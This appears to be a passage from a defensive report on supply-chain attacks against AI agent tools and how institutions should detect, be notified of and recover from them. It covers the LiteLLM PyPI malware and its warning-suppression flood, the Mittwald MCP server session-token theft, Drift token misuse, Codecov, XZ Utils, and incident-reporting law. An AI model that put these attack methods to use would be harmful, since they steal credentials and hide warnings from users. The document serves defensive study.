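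LiteLLM's build process used the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the compromised scanner stole the token that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. The attackers used it to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They passed the standard integrity checks because the attackers had published them with genuine credentials.

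Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor that day. The plugin installed LiteLLM because one of its components needed it. Soon afterwards, McMahon's computer ran out of memory and stopped responding.

A mistake by the attackers caused the crash. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing, but that copy also ran the file and launched a third, and so on until the memory was full. McMahon traced the problem to the file. Willison (2026) quotes from McMahon's conversation with the AI model Claude, which confirmed the malicious code in a fresh download and suggested reporting it to PyPI's security address. Claude helped with the diagnosis only after the crash had alerted a person.

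### How the attackers hid the warning

McMahon reported the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. At 12:44, the attackers began flooding the report with automated comments. Snyk counted 88 from 73 accounts in 102 seconds. The accounts belonged to real developers whose credentials the attackers had stolen earlier. About three quarters of the accounts had also been used in a similar flood in a discussion of the Trivy compromise. The attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report as "not planned".

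A user who checked the project's official page at that point would have found a closed report full of irrelevant comments. The attackers controlled the maintainer's account, but the warning still spread through channels outside their control. A discussion on the website Hacker News had begun at 12:36, and PyPI received 13 reports through a button for reporting malware.

Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

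| Source | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's managers | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | About 3 hours |

The shortest figure, from Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), can't be right, because PyPI didn't block the package before it received the first report, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026). For its figure, Snyk assumes that PyPI blocked the package at about 13:38, a time that NHS Digital (2026) repeats in an alert to health organisations. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the most reliable, because PyPI carried out the block and has the records.

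In that time, users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a figure of over 40,000. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or some 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes, so nearly half of the usual installations fetched the newest version automatically. The rest were mostly safe because their users had pinned an older version.

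PyPI now recommends that developers wait, for example three days, before installing a new release. Such a wait would have protected every LiteLLM user. But McMahon found the malware by installing it within about an hour, so the advice works only if someone else examines new releases during the wait. Waiting also delays security fixes unless users exempt them.

Many users learned of the compromise from social media and forums. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion site, one user copied in a warning and asked others to confirm it. The user had looked for version 1.82.8 but found only 1.82.6, and wondered whether PyPI had reversed the change. Another participant pointed to LiteLLM's own notice, *Security Update* (2026). Over several days, the project added details to the notice, including another address that the malware contacted and fingerprints of the versions the project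 had found to be safe.

### Two later attacks on Python libraries

Three days after the attack on LiteLLM, the same group published two malicious versions of telnyx, a library for telephone services. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from researchers it trusts, and this time their reports triggered an automatic block. The malicious versions were still available for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than the malicious versions of LiteLLM had been. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, although security researchers already knew the group was active.

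LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release process with isolated environments and stricter checks, but attackers compromised it again on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the release process built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which contained malware that stole credentials. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid. The company published updates during the day. Two days later it warned that some of them had been wrong or incomplete, so users who had acted on the first notice had to check their response against the later account.

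### Mittwald's hosted MCP server

Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites, databases and email accounts through AI assistants. Anthropic listed the server among Claude's connectors. On 7 November 2026, Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a day-by-day account of an attack on the server.

David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises Meyer's account in English. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, the same evening much of the industry was dealing with a serious flaw in the programming language PHP. Two days later, the attacker began using Mittwald's platform like an ordinary customer, registering test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October, the attacker opened another account and exploited the server flaw five minutes later.

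The flaw let the attacker read the session tokens of customers who used the server. A service issues a session token when someone logs in and then accepts it as proof of the login, so anyone who steals it needs neither the password nor a second factor. Each stolen token gave the attacker access to every project the customer could open.

On 4 November, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems. It traced the attack to the MCP server and switched the server off, eight days after the break-in. Investigators found 56 compromised customer projects. The company attributes the delay to the attacker's efforts to imitate normal use.

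Meyer also found that some of the attacker's steps were only seconds apart, much faster than a person could work, and concluded that the attacker had used AI. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, points out that conventional scripts are also that fast. Whatever the explanation, Mittwald's logs contained a pattern that a monitor could have looked for before 4 November.

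A customer's agent would have had trouble detecting this attack from the server's answers. The attacker didn't need to change them, because the stolen tokens gave direct access to the customer's projects. Customers could at most have found traces in those projects. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports the company's advice that customers look for unfamiliar keys and for remote-access users they had not created.

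Mittwald emailed the affected customers, published an FAQ, and told everyone who had used the server since 27 October to assume that the attacker had compromised their account. Many customers were agencies, so Mittwald also gave them draft messages to send to their own clients. Because the tool was hosted, the company could shut it off for everyone at once, which the npm registry couldn't do for installed copies of postmark-mcp.

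The attackers returned on the night of 12 November through a flaw in Mittwald's website. The company closed its customer systems again until the next day and found no sign that the attackers had reached its internal systems. By 13 November, it had not said whether the original flaw was in its own code or in a shared MCP library. If the flaw was in a library, other companies' servers could have it too.

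### Salesloft Drift

Drift, an AI chat agent from the US company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites and passes their details to sales staff. To do this, it needs access to those companies' records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Each company grants this access once, and Drift then holds a token that Salesforce accepts without further approval.

In August 2025, an attacker who had stolen these tokens used them to copy data directly from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers dated the activity to 8–18 August and estimated that it affected more than 700 organisations. The attacker searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys, which customers had sometimes included in support messages. A later investigation found that the attacker had entered Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March.

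Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue in Drift but did not explain how. The two companies notified Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, on 23 August. By then, the logs in Cloudflare's own account had contained evidence of the attack for six days, as the attacker had finished copying its support records on 17 August.

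The attacker's requests to Salesforce appeared to come from Drift, an approved application, and carried a valid token. They differed from Drift's normal requests in volume and network address. The identity company Okta had restricted its token to known addresses, so the attacker tried to use it and failed. This restriction works only if the vendor uses fixed addresses and the attacker isn't sending requests from the vendor's own machines.

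*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes similar attacks as part of a wider pattern in which intruders steal keys and tokens from software vendors and use them to reach the vendors' customers.

### Codecov and XZ Utils

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers used a script from Codecov's website to send in their results, and many downloaded a fresh copy for every build. On 31 January 2021, an attacker began altering the script so that it also sent the attacker passwords and keys from customers' build machines.

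Codecov also published a checksum, or hash, of the script on GitHub. On 1 April, a customer reported that it didn't match the checksum of the script they had downloaded. Any customer could have found this mismatch during the previous 60 days, because the attacker had changed the script but not the published checksum, which was on a different system. Codecov notified its other customers on 15 April. Until then, they didn't know they had to replace the stolen passwords and keys.

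XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service. As with the backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues studied, a tester without the key could not have activated it.

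Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils through its side effects. While measuring the speed of a database, he saw that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He remembered odd memory errors from an earlier test, traced both problems to XZ Utils, and published the finding on 29 March, 34 days after the compromised version was released. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that institutions normally run.

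The Codecov customer relied on a formal baseline, the published checksum, while Freund relied on an informal one, his rough knowledge of how long a login should take. Neither checked whether the tool's main output was correct.

### Who noticed first

| Tool | What changed | First sign | Who noticed | Exposure window | How other users learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Tool copied every email to its developer | New behaviour in a release | Security company | Unclear; lasted until each user removed the tool | Koi's report and security bulletins |
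| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two releases stole passwords and keys | A computer ran out of memory | A user | 2 hours 32 minutes on PyPI | Forums, social media and official alerts |
| Mittwald | Attacker read customers' session tokens | Unusual behaviour in a company system | The operator | 8 days | Emails and the company's website |
| Salesloft Drift | Attacker used stolen tokens to copy customers' data | Not explained publicly | The operator | About 12 days of token misuse | Notices from Salesloft, Salesforce and Google |
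| Codecov | Script stole passwords and keys | A checksum didn't match | A customer | 60 days | Notice from Codecov two weeks later |
| XZ Utils | Release contained a backdoor | Logins took half a second longer | A user | 34 days | Public mailing list and Linux projects |

In the LiteLLM, Codecov and XZ Utils cases, one user noticed a problem and thousands of others heard about it afterwards. In the Mittwald and Drift cases, the operator alerted its customers. Nearly every institution that used one of these tools therefore first learned of the compromise from an outside party, as DigiNotar's customers did in 2011.

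Who could discover a compromise depended partly on whether the tool ran locally or was hosted. Outsiders could examine the code of local software or notice its effects on their own machines, and they found all four of those compromises. Mittwald and Drift were hosted, and the operator of each had the best evidence. Drift's customers had records of the attacker's later requests to Salesforce, but only because Salesforce, a separate service, kept logs for them.

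The exposure windows don't measure the same thing in every row. For LiteLLM, the window ended when PyPI blocked the package, but a machine that had already installed it remained compromised until somebody cleaned it. Stolen passwords also stay useful to an attacker until their owner changes them. An institution can therefore be exposed for much longer than the table shows.

These attackers stole data or credentials, or prepared a way into other machines, while the tools kept working normally. None is known to have given agents false answers, which is what the compromised check_payee service does. The known-answer tests and output baselines that researchers have developed would probably have missed all six compromises.

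### Figures for intrusions in general

Six cases are too few for statistics. The security company Mandiant, which belongs to Google, publishes figures on a much larger group, the intrusions that its staff investigated during the year. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives these results for 2025:

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All intrusions | Ransomware only |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
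| Someone outside | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Attackers announce themselves mostly when they want a ransom. An attacker who controls a payee-checking service has no reason to announce it. Among compromises that attackers did not announce, organisations discovered about 60% themselves and heard of the other 40% from outsiders.

Organisations have become better at detecting intrusions themselves. In 2024, they discovered 43% of intrusions, and outsiders reported another 43%. But the median time that attackers remained undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who obtained remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions of both kinds went undetected for a median of 122 days.

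According to an article reposted on longform.social, the same research found that attackers had been present for a median of nine days when the organisation discovered the intrusion itself and 25 days when an outsider reported it. Organisations may find the easier intrusions quickly themselves, leaving the harder ones for others to report, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders are slower.

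These figures describe break-ins to organisations' own systems, not compromises of the tools they use, so they would probably overstate how often organisations detect compromised tools internally. Mittwald noticed the attack on its own server, which would count as an internal discovery under Mandiant's method, but every affected customer learned of it from Mittwald. If the company behind check_payee found its own compromise and told the fifty banks, only one of the 51 organisations would have detected it internally.

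### Compromises that nobody found

Several of these compromises were discovered because the attacker made a mistake. The LiteLLM malware crashed the machine it was meant to steal data from. The XZ Utils backdoor slowed down logins, and Codecov's attacker left the original checksum in place. The developer of postmark-mcp added an undisguised line to code that anyone could read. More careful attackers may have compromised other tools without leaving such signs.

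Without the crash on McMahon's computer, the LiteLLM malware might have taken hours or days longer to discover. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* goes too far in arguing that nobody would have noticed it if the attackers had been better programmers. The argument has some support, because the file that caused the crash was only in version 1.82.8. If the attackers had stopped after 1.82.7, thirteen minutes earlier, McMahon's computer would not have crashed in that way. But researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI, and they reported telnyx within two hours although its malware had no known bug of this kind.

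The public record can greatly overstate the share of compromises that cause obvious problems. Suppose attackers compromise 200 tools. Half of the compromises cause crashes or other obvious problems, and people discover 90% of these. The other half are quiet, and people discover 5%. The public record then contains 95 cases, only five of them quiet. A reader would conclude that about 95% of compromises cause obvious problems, when the true figure is 50%, and could not tell that another 105 compromises had occurred.

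This also makes it hard to tell why the table contains no false answers. The known cases fit two explanations. Attackers may prefer to steal passwords, which they can use or sell immediately, whereas a false clearance is useful only to someone with a fraudulent payment to make. Or false answers may be just as common but go unnoticed, because a victim who pays a fraudster usually blames the fraudster and not the tool that checked the account.

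Known exposure windows are probably too short, because a compromise enters the statistics only when somebody discovers it, and those that have lasted longest may not have been discovered yet. Mandiant's median for how long intrusions go undetected has the same problem. Some of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 involved malware called BRICKSTORM, which had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. An institution that judged its safety by whether its 2024 records showed such malware would have found none, because the discovery came a year later.

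## Who must tell the users of a compromised tool, and what can they do with the notice?

In the real cases, almost every affected institution learned of the compromise from someone else. A warning shortens the exposure window only if it reaches a person or program that can stop the agents from calling the tool.

### From the finder to the agent

Whoever finds a compromise usually reports it to the vendor or the registry. Once somebody has confirmed the compromise, a database publishes an advisory, a short structured description of the problem and the software it affects. A scanner at the institution compares the advisory with a list of the tools in use. If a tool matches, someone has to work out which agents call it and change their configuration.

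After the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the public part of this process took less than five hours. According to Snyk, the maintainers had replaced their keys by 15:09 UTC, and PyPI offered the project again at 15:27 without the malicious versions. Projects that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow and DSPy, changed their requirements the same day to exclude those versions. But the news spread first through forums for AI developers, so an institution that watched only the vulnerability feeds that security staff usually follow would have learned of the attack later.

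The remaining steps depend on the institution's own records. LiteLLM reached Callum McMahon's computer as a component of a plugin. An institution that had listed only the plugin would have found no match for an advisory about LiteLLM. The list therefore has to include each tool's components. It also has to include the agents that call the tool and a person who can suspend it. Microsoft recommends an inventory of approved publishers and a documented owner for every outside MCP server.

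Tools that employees connect themselves are likely to be missing from the list. Errico and colleagues point out that MCP lets users link several servers to an agent without an engineer, and that nobody then traces how data flow between them. They propose a private registry of permitted servers or a gateway that carries every call. With a gateway, the institution can look up which agents have used a tool and block it for all of them at once.

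### Advisories that a program can read

Many advisories use the OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) format, which Google introduced in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, now maintains. An OSV entry has an identifier, a description, and the registry, name and versions of each affected package. For LiteLLM, the part that a scanner needs would be:

- registry: PyPI
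- package: litellm
- affected versions: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

The scanner looks up the name and version of every installed package and reports any match. An entry can also give a range of versions. If a flaw entered a package in version 2.0 and the developers fixed it in 2.4, the range runs from 2.0 up to but not including 2.4. If the whole package is malicious, the range starts at zero and has no end.

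GitHub's advisory database publishes its entries in OSV format, and GitHub can alert projects whose declared dependencies match one. OpenSSF keeps a separate public collection of reports on malicious packages, also in OSV format. An institution can deal with most ordinary flaws by installing a fixed version, but a malicious package may already have stolen passwords or installed something else. Snyk therefore told users of the two LiteLLM versions to treat the whole machine as compromised, rather than just upgrade.

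Matching by version number works only if a version number always refers to the same code. In the attack on Trivy, the same label referred first to sound code and later to malicious code. An advisory about such an attack has to identify the code itself, for example by its hash, and the institution needs to have recorded which code it ran.

Hosted tools fit the format worst, because the operator can change the code without giving callers a new version number. If the company behind check_payee discovered the attack, a useful advisory would have to contain something like this:

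- service: check_payee, at its usual web address
- affected period: 3 March, 09:00 UTC, to 13 March, 09:00 UTC
- affected answers: "no concerns"
- affected customers: all

OSV has standard fields for versions but not for a period of service. A publisher could add the dates as extra information, but a scanner that reads a list of installed packages would have nothing to compare them with, so the bank has to compare them with its record of calls.

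### Removal and revocation

Some notices take effect even if nobody reads them. An attempt to install a package fails once the registry has removed it, and so does a call that uses an access token the service has cancelled. Salesforce protected Drift's customers this way, and Mittwald protected its own by switching off its MCP server. Agents handle a visible error much better than a false answer, so a refused call is relatively safe.

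But the failure often comes without an explanation. An administrator may assume that a cancelled token has expired and create a new one, which reconnects the agent to a service that is still compromised. If a package disappears, an automated build may get the same malicious version from the company's cache of earlier downloads. The npm registry reduces the confusion by replacing some malicious packages with empty placeholders that mark them as a security problem.

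Removal also does not affect copies that are already installed. According to Snyk, the LiteLLM malware set up a background program that contacted the attackers' server every five minutes for instructions. This program could keep running after both PyPI and the user had deleted the package. Therefore, when an approved tool disappears or a token stops working unexpectedly, the institution should find out why before it restores the connection.

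### What the law requires

Most laws on security incidents require reports to an authority. Fewer require the vendor to tell its customers, and those that do rarely set a deadline in hours. The table shows the main rules in the EU and the United States as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Are the tool's users told? | Free tool by a single developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
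| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers, to a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Yes, with no deadline in hours | Not covered |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Where appropriate, without undue delay | Not covered |
| DORA (EU) | Financial institutions, to their supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Depends on the vendor's contract | Not covered |
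| GDPR, Article 33(2) (EU) | Data processors, to the customer whose data they handle | Without undue delay | Yes, if the incident is a personal data breach | Only if the developer handles personal data for the user |
| Banking regulators' incident rule (US) | Service providers, to affected banks | As soon as possible | Yes, if the disruption is serious enough | Not normally covered |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure operators, to the cybersecurity agency CISA | Planned: 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | No | Not in force |

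### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products on the EU market. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most other requirements apply from December 2027.

The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A manufacturer must report both flaws in its product that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. An incident is severe if, for example, it has introduced or could introduce malicious code into the product or a user's systems. A malicious update to a commercial tool would therefore qualify.

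The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the fuller notification. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team and normally also to ENISA.

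Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and any steps they need to take. The notice should be in a machine-readable format "where appropriate", but the Act doesn't prescribe one. If the manufacturer doesn't tell users in good time, the response team may do so. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says manufacturers inform users according to the risk and don't have to disclose the incident publicly.

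The authorities may receive more useful information than the users. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer reporting an incident must enter on the form when it happened and when it was detected, at the latest in the 72-hour notification. Users need the first date to work out the exposure window, but Article 14(8) doesn't expressly require the manufacturer to give it to them.

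Many agent tools fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. Under the guidance, software counts as a product if the user receives it and runs it on their side. Software that runs remotely usually doesn't count, so a bank that calls check_payee over the web would probably have no rights under the Act.

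That could change if the checking company gave its customers a local connector to install. The connector would be a product, and the company's servers could count as part of it if the connector couldn't work without them. Two companies that offer the same check could therefore have different duties.

A free tool published by an individual is also outside the Act, even if the same person sells a paid version. If a company offers both, it has the lighter duties of an open-source steward for the free version. A steward must tell users about a severe incident only to the extent that the incident affects systems the steward provides for developing the software. A break-in to the system the steward uses to build new releases would qualify.

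The Act can apply indirectly to free software when a manufacturer builds it into a commercial product. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the manufacturer must report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise, reporting to the authorities is voluntary.

### Services, banks and personal data

NIS2, an EU directive that member states put into national law, is more relevant to hosted tools. It applies to sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing, and a hosted tool may count as a cloud service. A covered organisation must report a significant incident within 24 hours, report again within 72 hours, and submit a final report a month later. Where appropriate, it must also tell its customers without undue delay if the incident is likely to affect their service. Small companies are mostly exempt, so a specialist checking company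 with twenty employees might have no duty under NIS2.

DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial institutions, has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank, not the tool's owner, to report major incidents to the supervisor. If an incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell those customers. The vendor's duty to warn the bank comes mainly from their contract. DORA requires that contract to cover help during incidents and, for critical or important functions, reporting duties. A bank can use this requirement to get terms that the other laws lack, such as a warning within four hours that includes the start of the affected period, but it has no such contract with the developer of a free MCP server.

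Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf (a processor) must tell the customer without undue delay after becoming aware of a personal data breach. The customer then has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An attacker who controls check_payee can read the names and account numbers that the banks send, so the checking company would have to tell the banks if it is a processor. The false clearances alone might not count as a breach, because the law covers the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data.

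US federal banking regulators have had an incident notification rule since 2022. A company that provides covered services to banks must notify each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident has materially disrupted or degraded those services for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to do so. The bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about any incident that meets the rule's own threshold. This works well for an outage, but the owner of the compromised check_payee could argue that its service had not materially degraded, because the tool still answers all 2,000 of a bank's daily requests and gets 1,996 of them right.

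A broader US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is still waiting for the rule that would put it into effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to complete the rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule would require reports to CISA, not to a tool's users, though CISA could use those reports to warn others.

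The EU rules may also change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed on a negotiating position on simpler rules for data protection and incident reporting. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing deadlines continue to apply.

None of these laws would have required anyone to warn the users of a free local tool from a single developer, such as postmark-mcp, whose users Koi warned voluntarily.

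### Why notices fail or come late

A vendor's duty to notify begins only when it becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has occurred. If an attacker falsifies a few answers and the vendor doesn't notice, the deadlines may never start. If the tool's owner is the attacker, notification depends on the owner reporting its own attack.

Vendors of downloadable tools often don't know who their users are. A registry can count downloads, but it normally doesn't tell the vendor which people or companies made them, so the vendor can only publish a notice and hope that users see it. A hosted service can write to each account holder, although the address may belong to an employee who opened the account and has since left.

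Some vendors wait because they want to be certain, or because they fear losing customers. In the check_payee example, if the service stays online, each day between discovery and notice lets another 200 bad payees through across the fifty banks. Codecov waited two weeks after one customer's report before notifying the others. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a national response team may also hold back a report from its counterparts in other countries if sharing it would create a greater security risk, but the manufacturer must still tell its affected users during that time.

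A prompt notice can still go to the wrong person. A purchasing department may receive an email about "an incident affecting our verification API" without knowing that three agents in another department call that API before every payment. Even Cloudflare received three outside reports of its unauthorised certificates before the right team heard of them.

Attackers can also interfere with notices, as they did when they used a maintainer's account to close the public warning about LiteLLM. They could send false warnings too, urging users to install a "fixed" version containing malware or enter their passwords on a fake website. An institution can't always check a warning quickly, so its first response should do little harm if the warning is false. Suspending a tool for an hour usually does little harm. Installing new software could do more, so the institution should first confirm the advice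 through a contact it already had or a second, independent source.

Automatic suspension needs limits as well. If thousands of institutions automatically switched off any tool named in a public database, an attacker who got a false entry into it could disable a competitor's service at all of them. An institution can restrict automatic suspension to tools listed in a few well-run databases and have a person review each suspension soon afterwards. OSV entries can carry a withdrawal date, so a scanner can detect when a database has retracted an entry.

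ENISA explains that the national response team handles a report while it checks whether the sender may report on the manufacturer's behalf. Waiting for proof of identity could use up much of the 24 hours allowed for reporting.

### Suspending the tool and dating the compromise

Suppose a bank learns of the check_payee attack at 09:00 on 13 March. The checking company says the attacker gained control at 09:00 on 3 March. In those ten days, the bank sent the service 20,000 payees to check. The service flagged 400 and cleared 19,600, and about 40 of those it cleared were bad.

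The bank first blocks the tool for all its agents. This takes one change if their calls go through a gateway. Otherwise, somebody has to find every configuration that contains the tool's address. The agents also need instructions for working without the tool, because an agent that treats a missing check as a pass would be more dangerous than one that uses the compromised tool. The bank could hold payments to new payees, send urgent ones to an employee, or use a second checking service.

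Before anyone cleans or restarts a machine, the bank should save its logs and a copy of the tool's configuration. This matters most for a local tool, because reinstalling it may destroy the evidence of what it did.

Next the bank determines the exposure window, which ends when its last agent stopped using the tool. That may be later than the vendor's repair. The start is harder to establish, because the vendor may know only when it first saw signs of the attacker. If the attack began five days earlier than the vendor says, the bank would miss another 10,000 calls and about 20 bad payees.

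The bank can test the window's start date against its own records by rechecking the clearances from the day before. If the attack was already letting through four bad payees a day on average, the chance of finding none that day would be about 2% (e⁻⁴), and the chance of finding none over two days would be about 0.03%. If the bank finds false clearances, it moves the start date earlier and repeats the test. The test could still miss an attacker who began earlier with one false clearance a week.

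### Finding the false clearances

Once the window is fixed, the bank searches its call records for every request to check_payee during those ten days. It begins with the 19,600 clearances, because the known attack doesn't affect the 400 payees that the service flagged.

At ten minutes each, investigating all the clearances by hand would take about 3,270 hours, nearly two years of work for one employee. If the bank instead investigated a random sample of 500, it would have a 36% chance of missing all 40 false ones.

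The quickest method is to send the 20,000 payees to the repaired service and compare the new answers with the stored ones. The service should now flag about 440, including the 40 the bank is looking for, which the service cleared while it was compromised. The comparison will also turn up payees added to the fraud database since the original checks. If there are 20 of these, the bank has 60 payees to investigate, which is ten hours' work.

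This depends on the repair. If the attacker deleted entries from the fraud database, the service would clear the same accounts again even after its code was fixed. The company should therefore restore the database from a copy made before the attack.

If the bank doesn't trust the repair, it can check the payees with a second service. In the earlier example, two sound services disagreed on 1% of payees, or 200 out of 20,000. With the 40 false clearances, the bank would have at most 240 disagreements to investigate, which would take 40 hours. It can skip those where check_payee flagged the payee and the second service didn't. The bank still wouldn't find any bad payee that both services missed.

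The checking company could do much of this work once for all fifty banks. It answered a million of their requests in the ten days and let through about 2,000 bad payees. It could repeat all the requests and send each bank a list of the answers that changed. But an attacker who controlled the company's systems may have altered its logs, so each bank should check the list against its own logs.

### Correcting the decisions

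Once the bank has the list of 40 payees, it still has to search its payment system for everything it sent to their accounts, including payments made after the window closed. The bank may have stored a payee as an approved recipient after the service cleared it, in which case later payments would have gone through without a call to check_payee.

The bank should start with the most recent payments, because that money is most likely to still be in the fraudster's account. For each payment, it asks the receiving bank to freeze or return the money, tells the customer, and removes the payee's approved status. The bank also has to correct any other records that used the false answer. For example, an agent may have written "supplier verified" in its notes and may rely on them next month.

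The effects of other compromised tools are harder to trace. If a search service supplied a false fact, an agent may have used it in a report that several people read before making a decision. Repeating the search would show that the answer was wrong, but the institution could find the affected decision only if it had a record of which answers went into which report.

The bank's own reporting deadlines run while it does this work. Under DORA, a European bank may have to send its supervisor a first report within hours, and under the GDPR it has 72 hours to report the exposure of payees' details. It has to file estimates and correct them later.

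### Replacing credentials and using the tool again

For a hosted tool, the bank must replace the token it uses to call the service and any other credentials that its agents sent there. It should also cancel the old ones, because an old token sometimes keeps working after a new one is issued.

A malicious local tool may have read everything on the machine. For users who installed the compromised LiteLLM versions, Snyk lists the secrets to replace, including remote-login keys, cloud and database passwords, access keys for AI models and cryptocurrency wallets. It also recommends building a fresh environment instead of upgrading the existing one. The fresh environment needs to come first, because if the institution put new passwords on a machine where the malware was still running, the attacker could steal those as well.

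Before pressure builds to restore the tool, the institution should decide what would justify using it again. For check_payee, the bank could require an explanation of how the attacker got in, evidence that the company has closed that route, and correct answers for all 40 accounts now known to be bad. The last test is necessary but weak, because an attacker who still had access would know those accounts had been exposed and could make the service flag them.

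A better test is to run the repaired service alongside a second one for a few days and investigate every conflict before releasing the payment. Two days without a false clearance would be strong evidence that the original attack had stopped, by the same calculation as for the start of the window, but wouldn't rule out a slower attack having replaced it. The bank should record a new baseline only after this trial.

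### What the institution must have logged

Every step after the suspension depends on records that the institution made before it knew of the attack.

| Record | What it allows the institution to do |
|---|---|
| The agents that use each tool, and the tool's owner | Suspend the tool everywhere |
| The time of each call, in one time zone | Find the calls in the exposure window |
| The tool's address, version and a hash of its code or definition | Match the calls with an advisory |
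| The complete request | Put the same question to a sound service |
| The complete answer | See which answers have changed |
| A number that links the call to the rest of the agent's task | Find the payments and reports that relied on the answer |
| The name of each credential the agent used, but not the secret itself | Replace the right credentials |

If the bank had kept only the times of the calls, it would know that its agents made 20,000 calls but not which payees they checked. It could try to reconstruct the list from its payment records. But without the stored answers, it couldn't tell whether the service had wrongly cleared a payee that it flags today or an employee had approved the payee despite a warning.

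The records for a tool of this kind take up little storage. If each record takes two kilobytes, 2,000 calls a day fill about 1.5 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a greater constraint, because the records contain names and account numbers and the GDPR doesn't allow a bank to keep personal data longer than it needs to. The bank can limit access to the records and set a deletion date, but it has to keep them long enough to investigate a compromise that is discovered late. When Codecov notified its customers, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had records for only about the last 16 of the 60 days of exposure.

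The records must also be stored where the tool can't change them. A local tool that runs with the agent's privileges may be able to edit a log on the same machine, so the institution should send each entry to a separate system as soon as the call ends.
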